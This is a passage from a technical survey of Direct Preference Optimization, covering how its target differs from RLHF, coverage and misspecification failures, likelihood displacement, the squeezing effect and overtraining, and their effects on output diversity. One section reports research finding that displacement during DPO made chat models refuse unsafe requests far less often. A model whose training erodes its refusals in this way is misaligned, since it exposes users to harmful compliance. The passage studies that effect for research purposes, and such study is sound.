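The extra loss of variety is greatest when people have no clear preference. If they are evenly split, the target keeps both responses, but a single label leads DPO to eliminate one. If they are split 80/20 and β = 0.1, the target already nearly eliminates the minority response, so an infinite gap would remove almost nothing more. *Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning* (2024) criticises DPO-style methods for treating labels as certain when human judgments vary.

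In principle, classical RLHF has the same problem, since its reward model minimizes the same kind of loss on the same labels. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that in practice developers regularize the reward model during training, which keeps its reward gaps finite, so PPO optimizes a bounded reward. They say DPO loses this protection. If they are right, DPO and PPO can have different targets even with the same pairs and the same β.

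They proposed IPO as a remedy. Its loss for a pair is (margin − 1/(2β))², so the best margin is finite even when every label agrees. If the reference model gives A and B equally often and everyone prefers A, DPO's optimum gives A 100% of the time at every β. IPO's optimum gives A 62% of the time at β = 1 but 99.3% at β = 0.1. The finite margin therefore preserves little variety at the values of β that developers usually choose. This may partly explain why IPO lost more diversity than DPO in Kwon and colleagues' experiment at temperature 1.0.

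Fisch and colleagues propose another remedy, reward model distillation. They train an ordinary reward model, then train the language model so that β · margin matches the difference between the two responses' scores. They prove that if the scores are finite and the pairs cover every response, the result is the KL-regularized optimum for that reward model. The method needs no samples from the model being trained, so it is also a way to pursue the shared target offline without infinite gaps.

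### Responses outside the pairs

Even a finite margin leaves most of the distribution undetermined. Suppose the reference model gives four responses, A, B, C and D, equally often, and the data contain only one label, which prefers A to B. In each of the first three policies below, A is nine times as likely as B, so all three have the same DPO loss for any given β.

| | A | B | C | D | Entropy (nats) | Effective number of responses |
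|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.20 | 3.3 |
| Policy 2 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.98 | 2.7 |
| Policy 3 | 0.009 | 0.001 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 1.1 |
| Gradient descent, separate logits | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 1.12 | 3.1 |

Policy 3 has collapsed onto C, a response that does not appear in any comparison. At β = 0.1, the policy is the KL-regularized optimum for rewards that place C 0.47 above A, and the label provides no evidence against such rewards.

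The last row shows one distribution an optimizer can reach. If every response has its own logit, DPO raises A's logit and lowers B's by the same amount, and doesn't change those of C and D. The model reaches the distribution in the last row when A becomes nine times as likely as B. This is the target for rewards that place C and D exactly halfway between A and B, but that placement comes entirely from the optimizer. If training continues until the margin is 10, A's share rises to 98.7%, and C and D fall to 0.7% each.

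In a language model, an update that changes the probabilities of A and B also changes those of C and D, in directions that depend on the model's weights, so the model can move towards any of the first three policies. The same gap in the data affects PPO at a different stage, when the reward model has to estimate scores for C and D. Once those scores are fixed, the objective has one optimum, and PPO samples C and D and applies the KL penalty to them.

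Fisch and colleagues prove a more extreme result for a dataset in which no response appears in more than one pair and each response has its own parameter. A distribution minimizes the DPO loss if it gives every rejected response zero probability and every preferred response some probability, however small, so almost all of the probability can go to responses outside the dataset.

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) draw a similar contrast between DPO and PPO in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* They prove that any policy PPO can reach by fully optimizing a fitted reward also minimizes the DPO loss, but that some policies that minimize the DPO loss are out of PPO's reach. In their counterexample, the reference model gives each of two responses half the time and never gives a third. The only label favours the first response over the second. A policy that gives the first response 10% of the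 time and the third 90% minimizes the DPO loss. PPO cannot produce this policy, because its target assigns zero probability to responses the reference model never gives.

Xu and colleagues also trained small neural networks on an artificial task with eight prompts and eight possible responses, using labels for only some of the pairs. DPO raised the probability of one response outside the data from 0.11 to 0.23, a milder version of the drastic outcome that the counterexample shows is possible. The KL penalty kept PPO from exploiting the reward model's similar mistakes.

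The counterexample also relies on a label that corresponds to an infinite reward gap. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) shows that small errors in the learned rewards are enough. In its construction, DPO learns the rewards of two responses almost perfectly but slightly underestimates both, and the missing probability goes to a third response that the reference model never gives. At β = 0.1, an error of 0.01 in each reward moves 9.5% of the probability to the third response, which makes the KL divergence from the reference model infinite.

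Song and colleagues prove that DPO needs "global coverage" to guarantee a near-optimal result. Global coverage means that, for some constant C, no policy the model could learn makes any response more than C times as likely as it is under the reference model. C is finite because a language model gives almost any text a nonzero probability, but it can be enormous. If the reference model gives each token of a 100-token response a probability of 0.5, and training could make the model give that response every time, C must be at least 10^30. With C that large, a guarantee whose error grows with C is too loose to be useful in practice.

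RLHF needs coverage only of policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model. The KL penalty, computed on fresh samples, keeps the trained model inside that region if the rewards are bounded. But the region can easily be large enough for the model to collapse. With rewards between −1 and 1 and β = 0.1, Song and colleagues' bound allows a divergence of 20 nats.

IPO doesn't solve this problem, because its loss also depends only on ratios. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues show that the loss has infinitely many minimizers when the data omit a response that the reference model can give. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) argues that real datasets almost always provide too few constraints to determine the policy, and that IPO therefore also fails to control the KL divergence.

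### Models that cannot represent the solution

DPO can miss its optimum even with unlimited labels and perfect optimization. A language model has far fewer parameters than there are possible responses, so it may be unable to express the true rewards through its probabilities. *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) proves that in that case DPO finds the expressible rewards whose predicted preference rates are closest to the true rates, with each pair of responses weighted by how often it appears in the data. Collecting different pairs can therefore change the solution.

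Their example has three responses: a good one with a reward of 1, the best one with a reward of 2 and the worst one with a reward of 0. The model has a single parameter θ and gives these responses probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^−θ and 1, respectively. The reference model has θ = 0. Making the good response more likely than the worst requires raising θ, which makes the best response less likely. If all the labels compare the good response with the worst, the results at β = 2 are as follows.

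| | Good | Best | Worst | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.00 |
| DPO | 51% | 19% | 31% | 0.88 |
| Best policy for the KL-regularized objective | 23% | 45% | 32% | 1.13 |

The last row shows the best this one-parameter model can do, which is what RLHF with accurate rewards would reach. DPO moves in the opposite direction and ends with a lower average reward than the reference model. The two trained policies are still about equally diverse (2.8 effective responses for DPO and 2.9 for the optimum), so a model can miss the optimum badly without collapsing.

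Gopalan and colleagues conclude that global coverage is not sufficient for DPO, since their counterexample has global coverage, with a reference model that gives each response a probability of one third. Song and colleagues prove that global coverage is sufficient when DPO also learns accurate rewards for the reference model's responses. The one-parameter model cannot learn accurate rewards for those responses, so the two results are compatible.

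It is harder to tell how much this matters for models with billions of parameters. Gopalan and colleagues proposed AuxDPO, which adds an adjustable correction to the implied reward of each training response, so that the model does not have to fit every preference through its own probabilities. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. Accuracy was 25.4% before training, 27.1% after DPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO. This gain would be expected if limited expressiveness had held DPO back, but the corrections could also have helped by absorbing labelling errors. Accuracy also does not measure how close either model came to its target.

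### What χPO changes

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) proposes χPO, a modification of DPO meant to reduce the harm from weak coverage. DPO compares log z for the two responses in a pair, where z = π(y)/π_ref(y). χPO instead compares z + log z and clips the difference to a fixed range.

The extra z comes from χPO's objective, which adds a χ² penalty to the KL penalty. The χ² penalty depends on the average of z over the model's own responses, which rises steeply when the model concentrates on responses that were rare under the reference model. If rewards lie between 0 and R, the KL-regularized optimum can make a response up to about e^(R/β) times as likely as it was under the reference model. Under χPO, the limit is of the order of 1 + R/β. For R = 1 and β = 0.1, these limits are about 22,000 and 11.

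Huang, Zhan and colleagues illustrate the difference with an example. For datasets of ten pairs, the reference model gives a safe response 50% of the time, two rare responses 5% of the time each, and a fourth response 40% of the time. The safe response has a reward of 0.5, one of the rare responses has a reward of 1, and the other two responses have a reward of 0. The learner is given all of this except which rare response has the reward of 1. About 12% of datasets this size contain neither rare response, so they don't help identify the better one.

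If the learner guesses wrongly, DPO at β = 0.1 gives the bad rare response 94% of the time and the safe one 6%. χPO gives the bad one 26% of the time and the safe one 72%. The effective number of responses is about 1.3 under DPO and 1.9 under χPO, compared with 2.8 for the reference model.

Here DPO has reached the KL-regularized optimum for the mistaken reward, and PPO would optimize toward the same distribution if it used that reward. The failure therefore occurs because the target is very sensitive to errors in the reward. χPO avoids most of it by using a different target.

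χPO also breaks the tie among the three policies that fit "A beats B" equally well. At β = 0.1, all three have a DPO loss of 0.589. Their χPO losses are 0.521, 0.575 and 0.588, so the most diverse policy has the lowest loss. But the reason is that it keeps A common. χPO discourages the model from moving probability to unseen responses, and it can still reward moving probability from C and D to A.

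The main theorem about χPO shows that the amount of data it needs to do nearly as well as a comparison policy depends on how well the reference model covers that policy. For DPO, the amount depends on coverage of every policy the model could learn. The proof assumes that the model can represent χPO's optimum and that its implied rewards are bounded. The theorem guarantees a high reward but does not address diversity. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, obtain a similar guarantee by training several policies on separate parts of the data and favouring responses on which they agree. Their proof covers only models with a separate parameter for each response.

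### How close do practical runs come?

The extreme solutions describe training that continues until the loss can fall no further. Real runs stop much earlier, which restores some of β's influence. A loss of 0.01 on a pair requires β · margin to be about 4.6, which means a margin of 46 at β = 0.1 and 4.6 at β = 1. Two runs with different values of β that stop at the same loss will therefore depart from the reference model by different amounts, as the penalty is meant to ensure.

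However, early stopping cannot by itself produce the right margins. At β = 0.1, the target margin is 4.1 for a pair on which people split 60/40 and 13.9 for one on which they split 80/20, but a single label per pair cannot distinguish the two cases. Fisch and colleagues add that training can reach the extreme solution sooner for pairs of similar responses than for pairs of very different ones, so one stopping point may be too late for some pairs and too early for others.

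Because the model uses the same weights for every pair, it can get some of the missing information from other pairs. If many pairs involve the same choice, such as whether to prefer a shorter answer, their labels will disagree, and the model cannot satisfy all of them by making every margin infinite, so it has to fit something like the average preference. Broad data make this pooling across pairs more likely and leave fewer kinds of response untested.

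Shared weights can also help a model generalise sensibly to unseen responses. Song and colleagues describe a model that represents three responses by their features, with the second halfway between the first and the third. If the data compare only the first two and favour the second, training makes the third more likely as well. From a uniform start, a margin of 1 between the first two gives the three responses probabilities of 9%, 24% and 67%. The model becomes less diverse whether this extrapolation is correct, as it is if reward varies linearly with the features, or wrong, as it is if the third response goes too far.

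Some evidence suggests that practical runs stay well away from infinite margins. Wills and colleagues report that, in earlier work, DPO often improved a model's ranking of preferred over rejected responses only modestly. A model with infinite margins would rank every training pair correctly, although it could still rank many new pairs incorrectly.

Fisch and colleagues' experiments also support this. They trained models to summarise Reddit posts, chose checkpoints using validation data, and compared DPO with their distillation method, whose reward gaps are finite. The two methods performed about equally well on unbiased preference data, but distillation did better when the researchers selected pairs that made length a misleading sign of preference. Infinite gaps therefore did little harm to quality when the data was unbiased, at least with careful stopping. However, the researchers measured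 only reward, not diversity.

Song and colleagues provide a more direct test. They trained Pythia models, a family of small open language models, on the same summarisation task using either standard DPO or HyPO, which adds to the DPO loss a KL penalty computed on fresh samples. A separate reward model scored the summaries, and GPT-4's judgements determined their win rates.

| | KL from the reference model | Reward score | Win rate |
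|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4B, DPO | 44.9 | 0.16 | 42.2% |
| 1.4B, HyPO | 27.1 | 0.37 | 46.4% |
| 2.8B, DPO | 69.0 | 2.43 | 44.4% |
| 2.8B, HyPO | 49.0 | 2.51 | 50.5% |

HyPO had a higher reward and a lower KL divergence than DPO at both sizes, so it scored better on the KL-regularized objective at every β. The DPO models therefore cannot have been at the optimum for this reward model at any β. The difference in reward at 2.8B is within the variation between runs, but the 20-nat gap in KL divergence is not.

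PPO also missed its target by a wide margin in one setting measured in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, so DPO is not unusual in falling short. But the two methods can miss in different ways. The extra 18 to 20 nats in the DPO runs could come from a narrower distribution, or from a shift, without any loss of variety, towards summaries that the reference model rarely wrote.

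## Where does the probability go when DPO lowers both responses?

When DPO lowers the probability of both responses in a pair, some of the lost probability goes to the model's most likely tokens, especially when training pushes down a response that is already unlikely. This narrowing comes from DPO itself, not from the target. But the model's outputs can also become more varied while both responses become less likely, and the main experiments on this mechanism tracked the probabilities of stored responses rather than the variety of new ones.

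### Likelihood displacement

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) define "likelihood displacement" in *Unintentional Unalignment* as a fall in the average log-probability of preferred responses while training lowers the preference loss. They call it benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse, for example because they mean the opposite.

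Razin and colleagues showed that displacement can occur even when a model is trained on a single prompt with one-word answers. Earlier studies had attributed it to limited model capacity, the initial SFT stage, or having many training examples and many tokens per response. Razin and colleagues asked a model whether a given statement was something it would say, and trained it with DPO using one word as the preferred answer and another as the rejected one. Each run had 100 steps at β = 0.1, and they repeated it with up to ten different prompts.

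| Model | Preferred over rejected | Largest fall in the preferred word's probability |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.77 |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 |

When the two words had similar meanings, some of the probability went to their opposites. Training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" over "Never" raised the probability of "Yes" by an average of 0.40 within five steps. The shift was brief, and by step 100 the biggest gains had gone to "no" and "No" with a space in front, which are separate tokens with the same meaning as the preferred one.

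The table also makes displacement look more lasting than it was, because it gives the largest drop between any two steps of a run. In the OLMo-1B runs that trained the model to prefer "Yes" over "No", the probability of "Yes" rose by 0.87 in the first five steps and then fell, but after 100 steps it was still 0.18 higher than at the start. In Llama-3-8B, the probability of "Sure" ended 0.86 higher than it started. Neither result is displacement under Razin and colleagues' definition, which compares the model before and after training.

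Their explanation starts from how a model computes logits. Each token has a vector, called an unembedding, and its logit is the dot product of that vector with a hidden vector representing the text so far. Training on a pair moves the hidden vector in the direction of the preferred token's unembedding minus the rejected token's. This also raises the logit of any other token whose unembedding points in that direction.

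For example, suppose the unembeddings are (−1, 1) for "No", (−2, 0) for "Never" and (1, 1) for "Yes". "No" minus "Never" is (1, 1). Moving the hidden vector by half of that difference changes the logits by 0 for "No", −1 for "Never" and +1 for "Yes". If the three words started with probabilities of 0.80, 0.10 and 0.10, they end with 0.72, 0.03 and 0.25. The margin between "No" and "Never" has grown, but "No", the preferred word, has lost probability to its opposite, "Yes".

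Razin and colleagues prove that, with a single prompt, the preferred token cannot lose probability if training changes only the unembeddings and keeps the hidden vector fixed. The same is true when every response has its own logit. Displacement therefore depends on the representations that responses share, which simple examples with separate logits leave out.

For longer responses, similarity between the hidden vectors also matters. Let h₊ be the sum of the hidden vectors over all positions in the preferred response, and h₋ the same sum for the rejected one. Razin and colleagues define the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score as h₊ · h₋ − ‖h₊‖². They ranked the pairs in a preference dataset by this score and trained models on groups of 512 pairs from different parts of the ranking. Preferred responses lost more probability in groups with higher scores and gained probability in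 the lowest-scoring groups. Two simpler measures of similarity, one based on shared wording, did not predict displacement.

Interactions between pairs can make displacement worse. In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) found that one gradient step on a single pair raised the probability of the preferred response and lowered that of the rejected one, but one step on a batch of pairs lowered the probability of many preferred responses. They attribute this partly to similarities in meaning between responses. The result fits the single-prompt experiments, where the probability of the preferred word usually rose in the first few steps and fell later.

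When Razin and colleagues used DPO to train chat models to refuse unsafe requests, displacement made the models refuse less often. The original models had written both responses in each pair, and for more than 70% of the prompts both were refusals. DPO lowered the refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4% in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and from 80.5% to 54.8% in Gemma-2B-IT. Training only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the drop. Because both responses in each pair came from the original models, displacement doesn't require rejected responses that the model would rarely give.

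### The squeezing effect

*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) describes a more specific mechanism that would reduce diversity, called the squeezing effect. Pushing down an unlikely output moves probability to the output that was already the most likely. This follows from one gradient step on a softmax, the function that turns logits into probabilities.

1. The log-probability of output j is z_j − log Σ exp(z_i), where z_i is the logit of output i.
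2. Its derivative is 1 − p_j with respect to z_j, and −p_i with respect to any other logit z_i.
3. A step of size η that pushes output j down therefore lowers z_j by η(1 − p_j) and raises every other logit by ηp_i.

When a step pushes down one output, the most likely of the others gets the largest boost. Suppose outputs A, B and C have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and η = 1. Pushing down C changes their logits by +0.6, +0.3 and −0.9. The table shows the result of pushing down C, B or A.

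| | A | B | C | Effective number of outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 2.5 |
| After pushing down C | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 2.0 |
| After pushing down B | 0.81 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 1.9 |
| After pushing down A | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.12 | 2.7 |

When the step pushes down C, B loses probability too, although nothing in the data counts against it. For small steps, the log-probability of an untouched output i changes by

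η · (p_i + p_j − S),

where S is the sum of all the squared probabilities. An untouched output therefore gains only if its probability is above S − p_j. Here S is 0.46, so when C is the target the threshold is 0.36, and B falls below it. When A is the target the threshold is negative, so both of the others gain. A more concentrated distribution has a larger S, and a less likely target has a smaller p_j. Both raise the threshold, so more of the alternatives lose.

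When the target is very unlikely, pushing it down moves probability almost entirely among the other outputs. Suppose the probabilities are 0.6, 0.3, 0.099 and 0.001, and a step with η = 1 pushes down the last output. The top output rises to 0.68. At most 0.001 of that gain can come from the target, so almost all of it comes from the two middle outputs.

DPO does little to stop such updates. The downward push on the target's logit is η(1 − p_j), which approaches its maximum as the target becomes rarer. The loss reduces η as the margin grows, but slowly. At β = 0.1, η is still about 40% of its initial value when the margin reaches 14. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a study of models that process images and text, similarly attributes squeezing to "easy negatives", rejected responses whose gradient remains too large even though their loss is already small.

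*3D-Properties* (2024) derives that the gradient with respect to the rejected response's probability becomes extremely large, while the gradient with respect to the preferred response's probability becomes very small. But the softmax keeps the gradient with respect to a single token's logits bounded, as in the third step above.

The derivation leaves out half of the DPO update, the upward push on the preferred response. When both pushes apply after the same prompt and the same preceding words, the ηp_i terms cancel exactly, so only the two responses' own logits change. Ren and Sutherland acknowledge this. After the two responses diverge, each push acts in a different context and squeezing can occur. But squeezing partway through a rejected response affects what users see only if the model still writes the text leading up to that point, or if the change carries over to other contexts through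 shared weights.

### Evidence of squeezing in language models

Ren and Sutherland therefore trained real models, Pythia and Qwen1.5 with 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters, on 5,000 preference pairs and tracked the probabilities of many kinds of response. During DPO the preferred responses, the rejected ones, paraphrases of both and unrelated sentences all became less likely.

To find where the probability had gone, they took each preferred response and added up the log-probabilities of the model's most likely token at every position. In one run, the sum rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. For a 100-token response, this would mean that the typical probability of the top token rose from 32% to 53%.

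Their remedy also tests the mechanism. They added the rejected responses to the SFT data, which made those responses more likely before DPO began. If squeezing depends on pushing down unlikely responses, this should weaken it, and it did. Other responses lost probability more slowly, and the top tokens ended up less dominant than in the standard procedure. After four passes of DPO, ChatGPT preferred the modified model's answers to the standard model's 69% of the time, and Claude preferred them 60% of the time.

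Mouiche and Bahi (*Gradient-Gated DPO*, May 2026) measured the same pattern in Pythia-410M, trained on 5,000 pairs from Anthropic's human preference dataset. The average log-likelihood of preferred responses fell by 11.90 and that of rejected responses by 26.35, while the log-likelihood of the model's most likely output rose by 5.85. A fall of 11.90 makes a typical preferred response about 150,000 times less likely, even though the margin between preferred and rejected responses grew by 14.45.

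They propose a gate that weakens the push on a rejected response once it has become unlikely. It works as follows:

1. Compute s, the geometric mean of the probabilities that the current model gives to the tokens of the rejected response.
2. Compute the gate g = σ(50 · (s − 0.10)). It is 0.99 when s is 0.20, 0.50 when s is 0.10 and 0.02 when s is 0.02.
3. Multiply the rejected response's log-ratio by g in the DPO loss, treating g as a constant when calculating gradients.

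The gate also keeps the loss from falling much when an unlikely response becomes even less likely, so the gradient stays large for longer and continues to raise the preferred response. A second version uses the 10th percentile of the token probabilities instead of the mean, so a few very unlikely tokens are enough to weaken the downward push on a response.

The table gives average changes in log-likelihood on Pythia-410M. Cal-DPO is a variant of DPO that ties the implied rewards to a fixed target.

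| | Margin | Preferred responses | Unrelated responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +14.45 | −11.90 | −27.55 |
| DPO after SFT on both responses | +8.86 | −12.20 | −20.27 |
| IPO | +8.48 | −0.95 | −7.82 |
| Cal-DPO | +7.77 | +1.03 | −3.02 |
| Gated DPO, mean | +8.48 | +1.17 | −1.42 |
| Gated DPO, 10th percentile | +8.90 | +1.30 | −3.86 |

Gating reversed the fall in the probability of preferred responses and nearly eliminated the fall for unrelated ones. Part of the improvement over DPO may come from a smaller margin, but gated DPO also did better than IPO at the same margin. Ren and Sutherland's remedy did not help the preferred responses here, though it reduced the fall in the probability of unrelated ones.

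Displacement varied widely between models. On the same dataset, DPO lowered preferred responses by 6.24 in Qwen1.5-7B but by only 0.06 in LLaMA-7B. Rejected responses in LLaMA-7B fell by 0.88, so training had hardly changed that model. Its small displacement therefore doesn't show that it is resistant.

Mouiche and Bahi also had GPT models compare answers to 30 prompts. Gated models won between 52% and 69% of the comparisons with their ungated counterparts. Neither these comparisons nor the log-likelihoods measure how varied a model's answers are. A good model should rarely give an answer that has nothing to do with the prompt, so the fall in the likelihood of unrelated responses is not a loss of useful variety.

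### Does displacement mean lost diversity?

When the probability of the preferred responses falls, variety can either increase or decrease. In the example with "No", "Never" and "Yes", the preferred word's probability fell from 0.80 to 0.72, but the effective number of words rose from 1.9 to 2.0 because the lost probability went to a word that had been rare.

Displacement is a poor measure of collapse because any change to the model lowers the average log-likelihood of the reference model's own responses, even one that makes the model more diverse. *MaPPO* (2025) summarises an argument from later work by Rafailov that relates this fall to KL divergence. If the reference model generated the responses, their average log-ratio is −KL(π_ref‖π), which can never be positive. For example, if the reference model gives A 90% of the time and B 10%, and training changes this to an even split, the average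 log-likelihood falls by 0.37 while the effective number of responses rises from 1.4 to 2.0.

According to *MaPPO*, that work concludes that DPO inevitably makes preferred responses less likely. This is too strong, because preferred responses are a selected half of the data. When both responses in each pair come from the reference model, the average change in the preferred ones is

(average margin)/2 − KL(π_ref‖π).

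The probability of preferred responses falls when the divergence from the reference model is more than half the margin. The formula includes how far the model has moved from the reference but not in which direction, so we cannot tell from this fall alone whether the model has collapsed or shifted to different, equally varied answers.

Displacement can also raise a model's token entropy without making its answers more varied in meaning. When Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03. On average, the probability of "yes" with a space in front rose by 0.69, and that of "yes" without one rose by 0.26. These are different tokens for the purpose of measuring entropy, but a user would get the same answer from either.

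Results for IPO also suggest that displacement and diversity loss are separate. IPO barely lowered the probability of preferred responses in Mouiche and Bahi's experiment, yet in Kwon and colleagues' comparison at temperature 1.0 it reduced diversity slightly more than DPO did. The two studies used different models and data, so this evidence is only suggestive.

The rise in the top tokens' probability is better evidence of narrowing, because a more dominant top token usually means lower entropy, but the size of the rise is uncertain. Over 100 tokens, Ren and Sutherland's increase of 50 in total log-probability would multiply the top token's typical probability by 1.65, while Mouiche and Bahi's increase of 5.85 would multiply it by only 1.06. Ren and Sutherland also measured the top tokens after the opening words of stored responses, and the trained model may seldom write those openings itself.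 To find out how much squeezing contributes to DPO's diversity loss, one could train models with and without the gate to the same margin and compare the variety of new samples.

### Negative gradients in on-policy training

On-policy methods also lower the probability of some responses. In GRPO, wrong answers have negative advantages, so they lose probability much as rejected responses do in DPO. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis that extends Ren and Sutherland's analysis to GRPO, points out that GRPO replaces its training responses at every iteration.

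Squeezing is weaker when a model trains on its own current samples, because it rarely samples outputs to which it gives very low probability, and so rarely pushes them down. Equal penalties on every sampled output would also cancel on average, much as in Wang and colleagues' result on entropy. In the example with A, B and C, the model samples A 60% of the time, and each penalty on A lowers its logit by 0.4η. The other 40% of the time, a penalty on B or C raises A's logit by 0.6η, so the average change is zero. The same holds for B and C. Nothing balances the penalties on a stored rejected response, which DPO keeps pushing down after it has become rare, even if the reference model wrote it.

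Displacement does occur in on-policy training. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, sampled eight answers to each mathematics question, made a single GRPO update, measured the change in the correct answers' log-likelihood, and reset the model before the next question. The correct answers became only slightly more likely for some questions and less likely for others. Removing the negative advantages often made the gains in likelihood several times larger. Gains were smallest when the wrong answers were nearly right or had the right result in the wrong format. This is consistent with Razin and colleagues' finding that displacement is worst when the two responses are similar.

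Negative gradients were still useful overall. A model trained without them scored 1.3% lower on average than one trained with ordinary GRPO. Deng and colleagues therefore reduce the penalty only on the tokens in wrong answers that most harm the correct answers.

Unlikely wrong responses can also harm correct ones in on-policy training. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025), which studies models that use search tools, shows mathematically that a wrong response does more harm when the model gave it a low probability or when its representation is similar to that of a correct response. Sampling from the current model makes very unlikely responses less common in the training data, but long responses will still contain some unlikely tokens.

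Huo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SPS*, go further and argue that squeezing is a key cause of entropy collapse in GRPO. They measured Pass@128, the share of problems a model solves at least once in 128 attempts, which depends on finding varied solutions. As GRPO training continued, Pass@128 on a set of competition problems did not rise steadily. To counter this, they alternated GRPO with a stage that trains the model to imitate its own earlier responses, with extra weight on the unlikely ones. With this method, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B reached a Pass@128 of 63.33% on another competition benchmark, 10 points higher than with GRPO.

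The improvement shows that GRPO had left correct solutions out of reach, but it doesn't show that squeezing was the reason, because the on-policy feedback loop would have the same effect. The two also overlap. Suppose A and C are correct, B is wrong, and their probabilities are again 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The average on-policy update raises A's logit relative to C's, and 70% of that increase comes from the penalties on B. Squeezing is therefore part of the feedback loop here, and measuring diversity after training cannot separate their effects.

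Squeezing from very unlikely responses should be stronger in offline DPO than in online DPO, so if it were the main cause of diversity loss in DPO, the offline version would lose more diversity. Lanchantin and colleagues trained a model to invent people and found that online DPO lost more, although their online run was eight times as long.

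## What happens to diversity when DPO is overtrained?

Overtraining means continuing preference training after the quality of the model's responses has peaked. Under DPO, this keeps moving the model away from the reference model, and the KL divergence between them does not settle at a value fixed by β within the one or two epochs (passes through the data) that most studies cover. The effect on diversity is less clear, because the next-token distribution can broaden before it narrows, and the model's wording can become more varied across prompts even while its choices at each position narrow.

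### Convergence or drift

If DPO converges to the KL-regularized optimum, KL divergence and diversity should level off at values set by β. If the loss has no finite minimum, as when each pair has a single label, the margins should keep growing as long as training continues.

The two cases can look alike because drift slows down. Suppose responses A and B each have their own logit, β is 0.1, and training uses plain gradient descent with a constant step size. If 60% of the labels favour A, the margin settles at 4.1. If every label favours A, the margin keeps growing. It reaches about 21 after ten times as many steps as it took to reach 4.1, and about 45 after a hundred times as many. In the long run, doubling the training time adds (log 2)/β, or about 6.9, to the margin. A curve that flattens towards the end of an epoch may therefore still be drifting.

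A final KL divergence that depends on β also doesn't distinguish convergence from drift. Both would produce this dependence, drift because a given loss corresponds to a larger margin when β is smaller. Falling quality is also consistent with both. If the model has learned the wrong rewards, the target distribution may be poor, and the model could pass through a better one while converging to it. The clearest sign of drift would be a KL divergence that keeps rising through long training.

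### KL divergence and quality during training

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and SLiC at seven values of β. Each run made one pass through about 92,000 preference pairs, and GPT-4 judged how often the model's summaries beat those in the dataset.

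Quality rose and then fell as KL divergence grew. At small β, most runs performed best within the first quarter of the epoch, and KL divergence kept rising "almost monotonically" afterwards. With batches of 128 pairs, a quarter of an epoch is about 180 updates, and only about 30 of those came after the learning rate reached its full value. The smallest model drifted furthest and deteriorated almost at once.

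In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) had found that the win rate peaked even earlier. They trained Pythia 2.8B on dialogues for two epochs at β = 0.1. The win rate was highest within the first tenth of an epoch, when the answers were already almost twice as long as the SFT model's. After that, only KL divergence and length increased.

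Answer length affects both the win rate and KL divergence. GPT-4 tends to pick longer answers, so an early jump in length can produce an early peak in the win rate. KL divergence adds up over tokens, so it can grow as answers get longer even if the model's next-token probabilities are no further from the reference model's. When Park and colleagues added a length penalty, the win rate improved throughout the two epochs and the model finished with less than 40% of the KL divergence. But length is only part of the explanation, because it correlated only weakly with KL divergence across their runs, and Rafailov and colleagues found that the same penalty did not prevent the decline in quality on summaries.

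Huang and colleagues, who proposed χPO, trained for longer. They trained Pythia 1B on the summarisation task for one, two or four epochs, and GPT-4o compared the resulting summaries with a baseline. The table gives the win rates.

| | 1 epoch | 2 epochs | 4 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, β = 0.05 | 55.8% | 50.3% | 38.0% |
| χPO, β = 0.05 | 56.5% | 56.1% | 48.0% |
| DPO, β = 0.005 | 14.7% | 3.4% | 0.5% |
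| χPO, β = 0.005 | 50.6% | 52.8% | 51.6% |

At β = 0.05, DPO's win rate fell about six points per epoch, and the decline had not slowed by the fourth epoch. A model at a fixed optimum would stop changing, so this run either had no such optimum or was still far from it. At β = 0.005, the win rate was so low after two epochs that it had little room to fall further. None of these experiments measured diversity.

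### Are infinite margins responsible?

The comparison of losses suggests that infinite margins are only part of the problem. SLiC's loss falls to zero once a pair's margin reaches 1/β, so that pair stops affecting the model. Yet SLiC's quality peaked and declined much as DPO's did. IPO, whose loss also has a finite best margin, did better. It generally ended with a lower KL divergence than DPO at the same β, and its quality hardly declined at 6.9B, though it still declined in smaller models.

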